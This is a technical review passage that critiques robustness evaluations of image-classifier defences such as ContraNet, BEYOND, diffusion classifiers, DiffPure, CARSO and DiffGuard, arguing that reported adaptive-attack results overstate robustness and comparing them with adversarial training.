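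Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet avoided this by giving each detector a loss term that falls to zero once the detector accepts the image. Yang and colleagues didn't try such a term, and they don't report an Orthogonal-PGD attack on just the metric and the discriminator, the two tests most likely to reject an image at this budget.

The 38.1% is therefore an upper limit on ContraNet's robustness, like the 63.7% before it. Changing the loss once lowered the figure by 25.6 points, and there is no reason to think the second loss was the best available. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten detectors in their 2017 study by choosing a suitable loss for each. The most effective attack on the deep Bayes classifier for CIFAR-10 matched the features of a clean image from another class. A similar attack on ContraNet could try to match the metric's features for a clean image of the target class and its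 reconstruction.

Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying Orthogonal-PGD blindly, because every evaluation has to adapt the attack to the defence's design.

### What the adversarially trained classifier adds

Replacing the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one raised robust accuracy under the same attack from 38.1% to 89.8%. Yang and colleagues present this combination as promising, but the adversarially trained classifier is fairly robust without any detector. On its own, it correctly labelled 57.14% of images attacked with AutoAttack. That is well above ContraNet's 38.1% with an ordinary classifier, even though AutoAttack succeeds if it produces any wrong label.

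The classifier probably accounts for more than 57 points of the 89.8%. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the one class the attacker wants, and Bryniarski and colleagues describe untargeted attacks as generally "an order of magnitude easier". The ContraNet paper doesn't report the same targeted attack on the adversarially trained classifier alone, so it doesn't show how much ContraNet adds. If AutoAttack's 57.14% is a fair minimum for the classifier, ContraNet adds at most 33 points.

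The 89.8% is also doubtful because AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of the same combination to 84.96% in the detector-unaware tests. An attack that ignored ContraNet therefore did more damage than one designed to fool it. An informed attacker can also ignore the detector, so, assuming both tests used the same budget, the combination's robust accuracy is at most 84.96%. An untargeted attack that also tried to fool ContraNet might reduce it much further.

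A later detector, BEYOND, shows the same pattern, although it does not generate images from labels. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced BEYOND, which compares an image with 50 altered copies of itself. A network trained without labels extracts features from all of them, and a small classifier attached to that network labels the copies. BEYOND rejects the image if too few copies get the label that the main classifier gave the original, or if their features differ too much from the original's.

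| System, at 5% false positives | Orthogonal-PGD, 0.01 | Orthogonal-PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ContraNet, metric attacked | 79.3% | 38.1% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 13.80% |
| ContraNet, metric attacked, with adversarially trained classifier | 93.7% | 89.8% |
| BEYOND with adversarially trained classifier | 96.30% | 94.50% |

The main classifiers and the losses differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. But at 8/255, BEYOND alone stopped far fewer attacks than ContraNet did, yet it scored higher when combined with an adversarially trained classifier. Its robust accuracy was 13.8% alone and 94.5% in the combination, so most of the combined score probably comes from the classifier. Here too, AutoAttack did more damage, even though it didn't target the detector. It reduced the combination's robust accuracy to between 81.3% and 84.4%, depending on which of four adversarially trained classifiers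 He and colleagues used.

Pairing ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier helped at smaller perturbation budgets, but above 0.1, ContraNet had higher robust accuracy under adaptive projected gradient descent with the ordinary classifier. Yang and colleagues still defend the combination at these larger budgets, arguing that the images that get through look more like the target class.

### Do the images that pass look like the target class?

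Yang and colleagues claim that images can get past ContraNet only by coming to resemble the target class. They call this self-defeat, the same idea as deflection in the work on capsule networks. They expect this because SSIM requires the attacked image to look like the synthetic one, the learned metric requires the two to have the same meaning, and the discriminator requires the attacked image to be of high visual quality. Since the synthetic image always shows the target class, the attacked image has to show it too.

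None of the three checks is secure at small budgets. SSIM rejects almost nothing at the 5% setting. The learned metric is a network that the attacker is trying to fool, so two images that pass it may still differ in meaning. The discriminator receives only the synthetic image, so it doesn't directly constrain how the attacked image looks.

The evidence is a set of sample CIFAR-10 images, shown after attack and with their reconstructions, at ten budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. The target classes are cars, horses, birds and cats. Yang and colleagues report that the images gradually come to resemble the target as the budget grows. This is hardly surprising at the top of the range, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any mid-grey pixel black or white. The L2 length of the change can then reach 27.7, compared with a maximum of about 1.7 at a budget of 8/255.

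The clearest comparison used a perturbation budget of 0.4, about 13 times as large as 8/255. With "cat" as the target, the image made against the adversarially trained classifier looked more like a cat than the one made against the ordinary classifier. It was also the only one of the two to get past ContraNet.

The designers made these judgements themselves and didn't ask other people to label the images, whereas Qin and colleagues had done so for house numbers attacked through a capsule network. Without such ratings, the self-defeat claim makes the results very hard to interpret, because even a low robust accuracy can count in ContraNet's favour if the images that passed had supposedly stopped being adversarial.

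The claim matters most at 8/255, where 61.9% of attacks succeeded. If a share s of the images that passed really looked like the target class, the true failure rate would be 61.9% × (1 − s). For that rate to be 10%, people would have to see the target class in about 84% of those images. This is unlikely when the changes are hard to see, and it would contradict the reason for limiting attacks to 8/255, which is that changes this small should not change the true class. Some images may have been ambiguous from the start, but they can hardly make up most of the 61.9%.

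### Later evaluations

A limited search found no independent re-evaluation of ContraNet, although one may exist. A comparison with BEYOND would have been natural, since Yijun Yang and Qiang Xu worked on both detectors. The BEYOND paper, *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, cites the ContraNet paper for its evaluation metrics and tests BEYOND with the same attack, but leaves ContraNet out of its tables. The project page for the paper's 2024 conference version adds another detector to the comparison, but not ContraNet.

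The BEYOND paper argues that informed attackers struggle because its detector's two tests pull the image in contradictory directions, so their gradients cancel out. The ContraNet paper instead attributes the difficulty to gradients that are nearly perpendicular. Conflicting gradients are a real obstacle for an attacker, and Orthogonal-PGD is meant to address them. However, it normally treats the detector as a single unit, and in BEYOND the conflict is between two parts of the detector.

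Training might make the detector more robust. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes adversarial training for detectors, which alternates between finding images that fool the detector and updating it to catch them. ContraNet's designers trained the learned metric on examples from projected gradient descent, but they don't describe training it on attacks aimed at the metric itself. This would be natural to try, since the metric is the part that failed. The retrained detector would still need testing against new attacks, because it may learn to stop only the kind it was trained on.

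Outside researchers can repeat the tests because cure-lab published the trained networks for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, along with scripts for all three adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. The scripts let users choose which losses to target. The instructions for Orthogonal-PGD list 200 or 40 iterations, but the paper reports 1,000, so anyone repeating the test should first check whether the number of iterations changes the result. Researchers could also run the attack on the traffic signs. ContraNet did better on those than on CIFAR-10 when attackers didn't know about it, but its designers' only published adaptive test on traffic signs is the one-step case study from 2021.

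## Diffusion and other recent generators in the same role

The attacks that got past ContraNet mostly fooled its learned metric, the network that compares the input with the synthetic image. A diffusion classifier doesn't need such a network. It is a generative classifier like ABS, but it scores each label by how well a diffusion model removes noise from the input when conditioned on that label.

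### Classifying by predicting noise

A diffusion model learns from images with known amounts of noise added. At noise level t, the noisy version of an image x is

xₜ = √αₜ · x + σₜ · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise, and αₜ and σₜ control the proportions of image and noise. The network receives xₜ, t and a label y, and outputs its estimate of the noise, ε_θ(xₜ, t, y). The classifier uses the network as follows:

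1. Add noise to the input at one level.
2. Predict that noise under each possible label.
3. Measure the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat this for the other noise levels and average the errors for each label.
5. Output the label with the smallest average error.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, link this error to the likelihood of the image. With L(x, y) for the weighted average error, the link is

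L(x, y) = E[ wₜ · ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖² ]

log p(x|y) ≥ −L(x, y) + C

where wₜ is the weight of each noise level and C is a small constant. If the two sides of the second line are nearly equal for every label, and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = exp(−L(x, y)) / Σ_c exp(−L(x, c))

Predicting the noise is also a way of reconstructing the image. Subtracting the predicted noise from xₜ and rescaling gives an estimate x̂ of the clean image, and

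‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖² = (αₜ/σₜ²) · ‖x − x̂‖²

The classifier reconstructs the input under every label and compares each reconstruction with the input. It does not need an encoder or a search for a latent vector, because the noisy image already contains the layout.

In the four-pixel example, if αₜ = 1 and every brightness is equally likely, the best denoiser for class A picks the A image closest to the noisy input. For the clean image (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1), the expected squared distance between the denoised and clean images is 0.04 + σ² under A and 2.02 + σ² under B, so A's is lower by 1.98 at every noise level. Measured as noise-prediction error, this gap is 7.92 at σ = 0.5 but only about 0.5 at σ = 2, so heavily noised copies count for much less unless wₜ corrects for it.

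### Moving the input before classifying it

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the plain diffusion classifier kept 35.94% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Chen and colleagues attribute this to imperfect models, because a theoretically optimal diffusion model kept 100%. But they define the optimal model as the one with the smallest error on the training and test images together, so it has in effect memorised every test image with its correct label. An attack at 8/255 moves an image by an L2 distance of at most 1.7, so the original usually remains the closest stored image. The 100% therefore shows little about how a better model would classify new images.

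Their practical solution is likelihood maximisation. Before classifying the input, the system changes it slightly to make it more probable under the diffusion model. It doesn't know the true label, so it uses the model's noise predictions without a label and minimises

E[ wₜ · ‖ε_θ(x̂ₜ, t) − ε‖² ], with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here x̂ is the adjusted image. The system takes five gradient steps, each with one randomly chosen noise level, and then runs the diffusion classifier on the result. As the researchers loosened the limit on how much the image could change, robust accuracy first rose and then fell, probably because large changes can turn the image into one of another class.

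The table compares this system, the robust diffusion classifier, with others on the same 512 images. The StAdv attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Robust accuracy here is the share of images that keep the correct label, since none of these systems rejects inputs.

| System | Clean accuracy | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
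| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

The robust diffusion classifier did well in both norms, while each adversarially trained network did well mainly in the norm it had trained for. The diffusion classifier's lead at 8/255 is 4.77 points, but this lead is uncertain because, with 512 images, the sampling error on the 75.67% figure alone is about 3.7 points in either direction.

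The score-based classifier also uses a diffusion-type model and Bayes' rule, but it had no robustness. It computes the likelihood by integrating along the path from image to noise, while the diffusion classifier averages errors over many noisy copies. This suggests that the added noise contributes more to robustness than the generative approach does.

Scoring ten labels one at a time is slow. The plain diffusion classifier took 9.76 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the diffusion network's last layer to predict the noise for all ten labels at once, which cut the time for the full system to 1.43 seconds.

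With ordinary diffusion training, this faster network classified only 60% of images correctly because its predictions for different labels were almost identical. It was neglecting the label, a familiar problem that didn't show in its image quality or training loss, both of which were about as good as the original network's. Training it directly to classify raised test accuracy to 82.48% but left it with no robustness and no ability to generate images. Training it to copy the original network's predictions for each label finally worked, although robust accuracy at 8/255 was 75.67% with the faster network, compared with 80.07% with the original.

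### How strong the attacks were

Likelihood maximisation is hard to attack with exact gradients because each of its steps already follows a gradient. Differentiating through those steps requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues instead used BPDA, treating the adjusted image as if it were the original on the backward pass, and used AutoAttack to make the updates.

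Exact gradients were available only for a version with a single likelihood step, which kept 69.53% accuracy under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA. The agreement supports BPDA, but one step is the easiest case for it. The full system takes five steps, and each further step can make the approximation worse.

Other checks are more reassuring. Gradients computed repeatedly for the same image pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 98.48%. Averaging over five or ten random samples per attack step instead of using one made no difference on 64 test images. The attack also reduced accuracy to 0% for the network trained directly to classify, so it can defeat at least one system of this design.

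Two of the other attacks seem to have failed. One copied the approach that broke the deep Bayes classifier, matching the class scores of an image from another class. Accuracy under this attack was 90.04%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 89.85%. The other, StAdv, did not change the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy, although it reduced the two adversarially trained networks in the table to 2.93% and 5.08%. The diffusion classifier may be immune to small shifts, but an attack with no measurable effect is poor evidence of robustness until someone rules out a mistake in the attack.

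The random choice of noise level is also suspect. An ordinary classifier placed after likelihood maximisation kept only 2.34% accuracy when each step averaged over all noise levels, but 71.68% when each step used one random level. Both versions have the same objective on average, so nearly all the difference comes from randomness. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness smooths the classifier's output and doesn't merely hinder the attack. But the 69-point gain is also what we would see if the randomness were obfuscating gradients.

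The full system depends less on it. With the original, slower network, the system kept 73.24% with averaging and 80.07% with random levels. The 73.24% figure is safer, although it also depends on BPDA.

The researchers also tested two harder datasets with smaller samples. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the system kept 53.12% accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 images from nine broad ImageNet categories, at a budget of 4/255, the figures were 58.40% and 56.64%.

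### A certified version

A certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the label, so it doesn't depend on whether the attacks used in testing were strong enough. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives two kinds of certificate.

The first applies to the plain diffusion classifier. Because its scores average over Gaussian noise, the probability it gives to a label can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. Dividing the top label's lead in probability by twice that rate gives a safe L2 radius. This radius cannot exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156. The average is far below what the measured accuracy suggests, because the proof assumes that the probability changes at the maximum rate along the attacker's whole path.

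The second uses randomised smoothing. The system adds noise of spread σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and outputs the label with the most votes. If the top label's true vote share is at least p_A and every other label's share is at most p_B, the label can't change within an L2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

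Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, but diffusion models train on them. The best version of the method handles each noisy copy as follows:

1. Remove the noise once without using a label, and keep the result as a reference image.
2. Add further noise to the copy at a series of higher levels.
3. Reconstruct each of these noisier images under every label.
4. Vote for the label whose reconstructions are closest to the reference image, using a weighted sum of squared distances.

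The table gives certified accuracy, the share of images that the system labels correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 512 images. The ImageNet figures use images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 32.8% |

Clean accuracy was 91.2% for the first three CIFAR-10 radii. The previous best method, whose models used extra training data, had a certified accuracy of 76.6% at radius 0.25 and 50.4% at radius 0.75.

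This guarantee is more dependable than the bound for ABS, which holds only if a search finds the closest image. Smoothing works with any underlying classifier, so a poor diffusion model would lower the certified accuracy without making the certificates wrong. A certificate can still be wrong because the method estimates the vote shares from a finite number of copies, but the method keeps the chance of this small.

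The certificates don't cover the L-infinity budget of 8/255. An L2 radius of 1.0 guarantees safety only up to about 4.6/255 if every colour value may change. The smoothing certificates also don't apply to the system with likelihood maximisation, because that system is a different classifier.

They also take a great deal of computation. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies, up to 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, which comes to up to 100 million passes through the network for each image, although the paper prints a billion. Using the same noisy images for every label reduced the random differences between scores, so eight noise levels were enough to preserve accuracy. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the system first discards unlikely labels with a quick estimate, then scores the rest more carefully.

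### Purification and the cost of exact gradients

Researchers first used diffusion models in this field to clean a classifier's input. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should drown out the attacker's perturbation, and the model should then restore a clean image. Like Defense-GAN, DiffPure cleans the image without using the classifier's label.

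The DiffPure paper reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% with a stronger attack. DiffPure's purification runs a large network about 100 times in sequence, so computing an exact gradient would normally require storing the intermediate results of every pass. The original evaluation saved memory with the adjoint method, which retraces the process backwards, but this method measured robustness poorly. Chen and colleagues instead stored some of the intermediate results and recomputed the others as needed. They then ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent with a larger step size, averaging each gradient over ten random runs.

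A small part of the perturbation survived the diffusion model and was enough to fool the ordinary classifier, but the attacked images rarely made the diffusion model generate an image of another class. In a separate test, replacing the ordinary classifier with a diffusion classifier raised accuracy to 69.92%.

In that separate test, which used the standard AutoAttack setup, DiffPure with its ordinary classifier kept 53.52% accuracy, nine points more than under the tailored attack. The robust diffusion classifier's 75.67% was measured with the same setup, so a more carefully tailored attack might lower that figure too.

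The attacks are also slow to run. If each step takes 1.43 seconds per image, a 100-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than 16 days on one graphics card, not counting the backward passes. This is why the tests use samples of 128 to 512 images, which leave wide margins of error.

Randomness can make a standard robustness test give inconsistent results. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to the input, passed it through a frozen diffusion model, and trained small classifiers on the model's inner features. One of these classifiers kept 56% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 39% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. It also kept only 44% under APGD, an attack that AutoAttack includes, so the 56% can't be a reliable measure of its robustness. The AutoAttack figures are all whole percentages, which suggests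 that they came from a small sample.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that this method's accuracy drops substantially when the attacker averages over the noise. They also held the noise constant in a similar classifier of their own. Its features withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network's, but they weren't competitive without adversarial training.

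Because of such problems, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation loops at test time, and the robust diffusion classifier uses both.

Designers can remove one of these difficulties by fixing the random numbers. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a purification method that minimises an expected reconstruction error, uses a fixed seed, so the same input always gives the same output. This makes tests repeatable and gives an attacker who knows the seed a stable target. But it does not shorten the computation, so an attack still has to differentiate through the whole optimisation or find a good approximation. The method also trains its classifier on purified images, which should help with the traces that purification leaves behind.

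### CARSO: reconstructing from the classifier's inner layers

Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi (2023), in *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, built a different kind of purification around an adversarially trained classifier. Their system, CARSO, works in four steps:

1. The classifier processes the possibly attacked image.
2. A generative model takes the classifier's internal representation of that image and produces several possible clean versions.
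3. The same classifier labels each version.
4. The system combines these outputs into one prediction.

An internal representation contains much more information than a label. If an attack changes the label of a truck image but leaves most signs of a truck in the inner layers, the generator may still produce a truck, and the second round of classification can correct the mistake. A check that generates an image from the label would produce the wrong class and reject the input.

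An attacker could also change the representation, as happened with the deep Bayes classifier's features on CIFAR-10. CARSO takes its features from an adversarially trained classifier instead of an ordinary one, which should make this much harder. That classifier probably also supplies much of the robustness, as a similar network did when it was paired with ContraNet's detector. CARSO never compares its reconstructions with the input, so it can't directly detect when the generator has produced the wrong thing.

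*Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Ballarin, 2025), the published version of the CARSO paper, reports a significant improvement over the best earlier results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The tests used AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations. The attacks targeted the whole system and were designed for random defences, so the results are stronger evidence than a test in which the attack ignores the detector. However, DiffPure's measured robustness fell by 27 points when other researchers computed its gradients differently, so CARSO also needs testing with attacks built for its generator.

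### DiffGuard: regenerating an input under its label

DiffGuard (Gao et al., 2023) is the diffusion system closest to the reconstruction check. It is meant to detect inputs from unknown classes, such as a photograph of a fish given to a classifier trained only on vehicles. Any label the classifier assigns to such an image would be wrong, so a picture generated from that label should look different from the input.

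The system first runs the diffusion model's denoising steps in reverse, without randomness, to turn the image into a noisy version that still encodes its content. It then removes the noise under the predicted label. Some versions strengthen the label's influence with classifier-free guidance, which replaces the noise prediction with

ε(xₜ, ∅) + ω · ( ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅) )

where ∅ means no label. Increasing ω pushes the picture further towards the named class.

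As with ContraNet, the designer has to balance copying the input against following the label. Starting from heavier noise gives the label more control but makes clean images harder to reproduce. DiffGuard stops adding noise when the image's quality falls below a threshold, typically about three fifths of the way through the noising process. Images from known classes reach this threshold sooner, so they keep more of their original content than unfamiliar images do, and the label influences them less.

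According to the *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* (2023), the ImageNet version used either a latent diffusion model with classifier-free guidance or an unconditional model with classifier guidance, in which a classifier's gradient steers each denoising step towards the label. Classifier guidance normally uses a separate classifier trained on noisy images, but its prediction differed from the protected classifier's for nearly 35% of images. DiffGuard therefore used the protected classifier's own gradient, computed on an estimate of the clean image.

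That choice makes sense for unknown classes but could fail under attack. Suppose a perturbation has made the protected classifier confident that a truck is a bird. If the perturbation survives the added noise, the classifier remains confident in the bird label, so its gradient is small. The result would still look like the truck, and the check would accept the wrong label. If the noise destroys the perturbation, the guidance should work as intended. Classifier-free guidance avoids this weakness because the protected classifier supplies only the label.

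DiffGuard's main tests used OpenOOD, a benchmark for recognising unknown classes, with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet supplying the known classes. It matched or beat existing detectors on CIFAR-10 and did well on difficult ImageNet cases. These tests measure whether a changed label produces a visibly different picture, which an adversarial check also needs. They don't measure resistance to attack, because nobody had altered the images to fool the classifier or the generator. To test resistance, an attacker could hold the wrong label fixed, as in the attacks on ContraNet, and differentiate through both the noising and denoising steps.

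### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model generates an image in parts, predicting each part from the earlier ones. It can compute the probability it assigns to an image directly, without averaging over many noisy copies. *PixelCNN++* did this pixel by pixel. Newer visual autoregressive (VAR) models convert the image into grids of tokens, entries from a fixed list, and predict these grids from coarse to fine:

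p(x|y) = p(r₁|y) · p(r₂|r₁, y) · … · p(r_K|r₁, …, r_{K−1}, y)

where rₖ is the grid at scale k. One pass through the network scores an image under one label.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* reduces computation further by eliminating unlikely labels early. The first five grids contain only 55 of the 680 tokens, but they often suffice to distinguish very different classes. On 100 ImageNet classes, the full method took 89 times less computation than a diffusion classifier and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

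It also needed extra training to make the label affect its likelihoods. This training rewards the model for giving an image a higher likelihood than a frozen copy of itself does under the right label, and a lower one under a wrong label. ContraNet's training on mismatched labels has a similar purpose. Classifier-free guidance, which makes generated pictures follow their labels more closely, made classification worse, so tuning a generator to produce convincing pictures doesn't necessarily make it better at checking labels.

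When the researchers added slight noise to an image's features, the decoded picture looked almost unchanged, but 69% of its tokens changed and the estimated likelihood shifted noticeably. Averaging over several noisy versions improved accuracy. An attacker might exploit this instability, although rounding to tokens also obfuscates gradients. The classifier didn't show the robustness to distribution shifts, such as changes in image style, that earlier work had found in diffusion classifiers. Even that robustness wouldn't have shown that it could withstand an adaptive attack, which is a much harder test.

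### Adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training remains the standard of comparison for these systems. By 2024, the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, with small modifications after training, had passed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and were close to 60% on ImageNet at 4/255. The robust diffusion classifier's 75.67% on 512 CIFAR-10 images exceeds 72% by about its sampling error, and the system takes more than 100 times as long to run as a single network.

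Much of the progress in adversarial training has come from diffusion models, which supply synthetic training images. Huang and colleagues used up to 50 million such images for CIFAR-10. They also trained the classifier to make its features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the original. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The diffusion model is not needed after training, so it adds no computation at inference, and an attacker has only the classifier to fool.

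Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for training. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters*, a 2026 paper, adds Gaussian noise to the image, smooths it with an edge-preserving filter, and combines this with adversarial training. In the paper's own comparison, the method ranks second on RobustBench under AutoAttack and uses about 35% of the training computation of the leading defences. If the noise is still random at test time, confirming the ranking requires attacks that average over the noise.

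Attackers have had more success against diffusion purification than against diffusion classifiers. Huang and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that exploit purification's dependence on randomness, but their evidence on the robustness of diffusion classifiers comes from the group that designed those classifiers. Huang and colleagues consider that these classifiers require too much computation for practical use, or even for a full evaluation on ImageNet.
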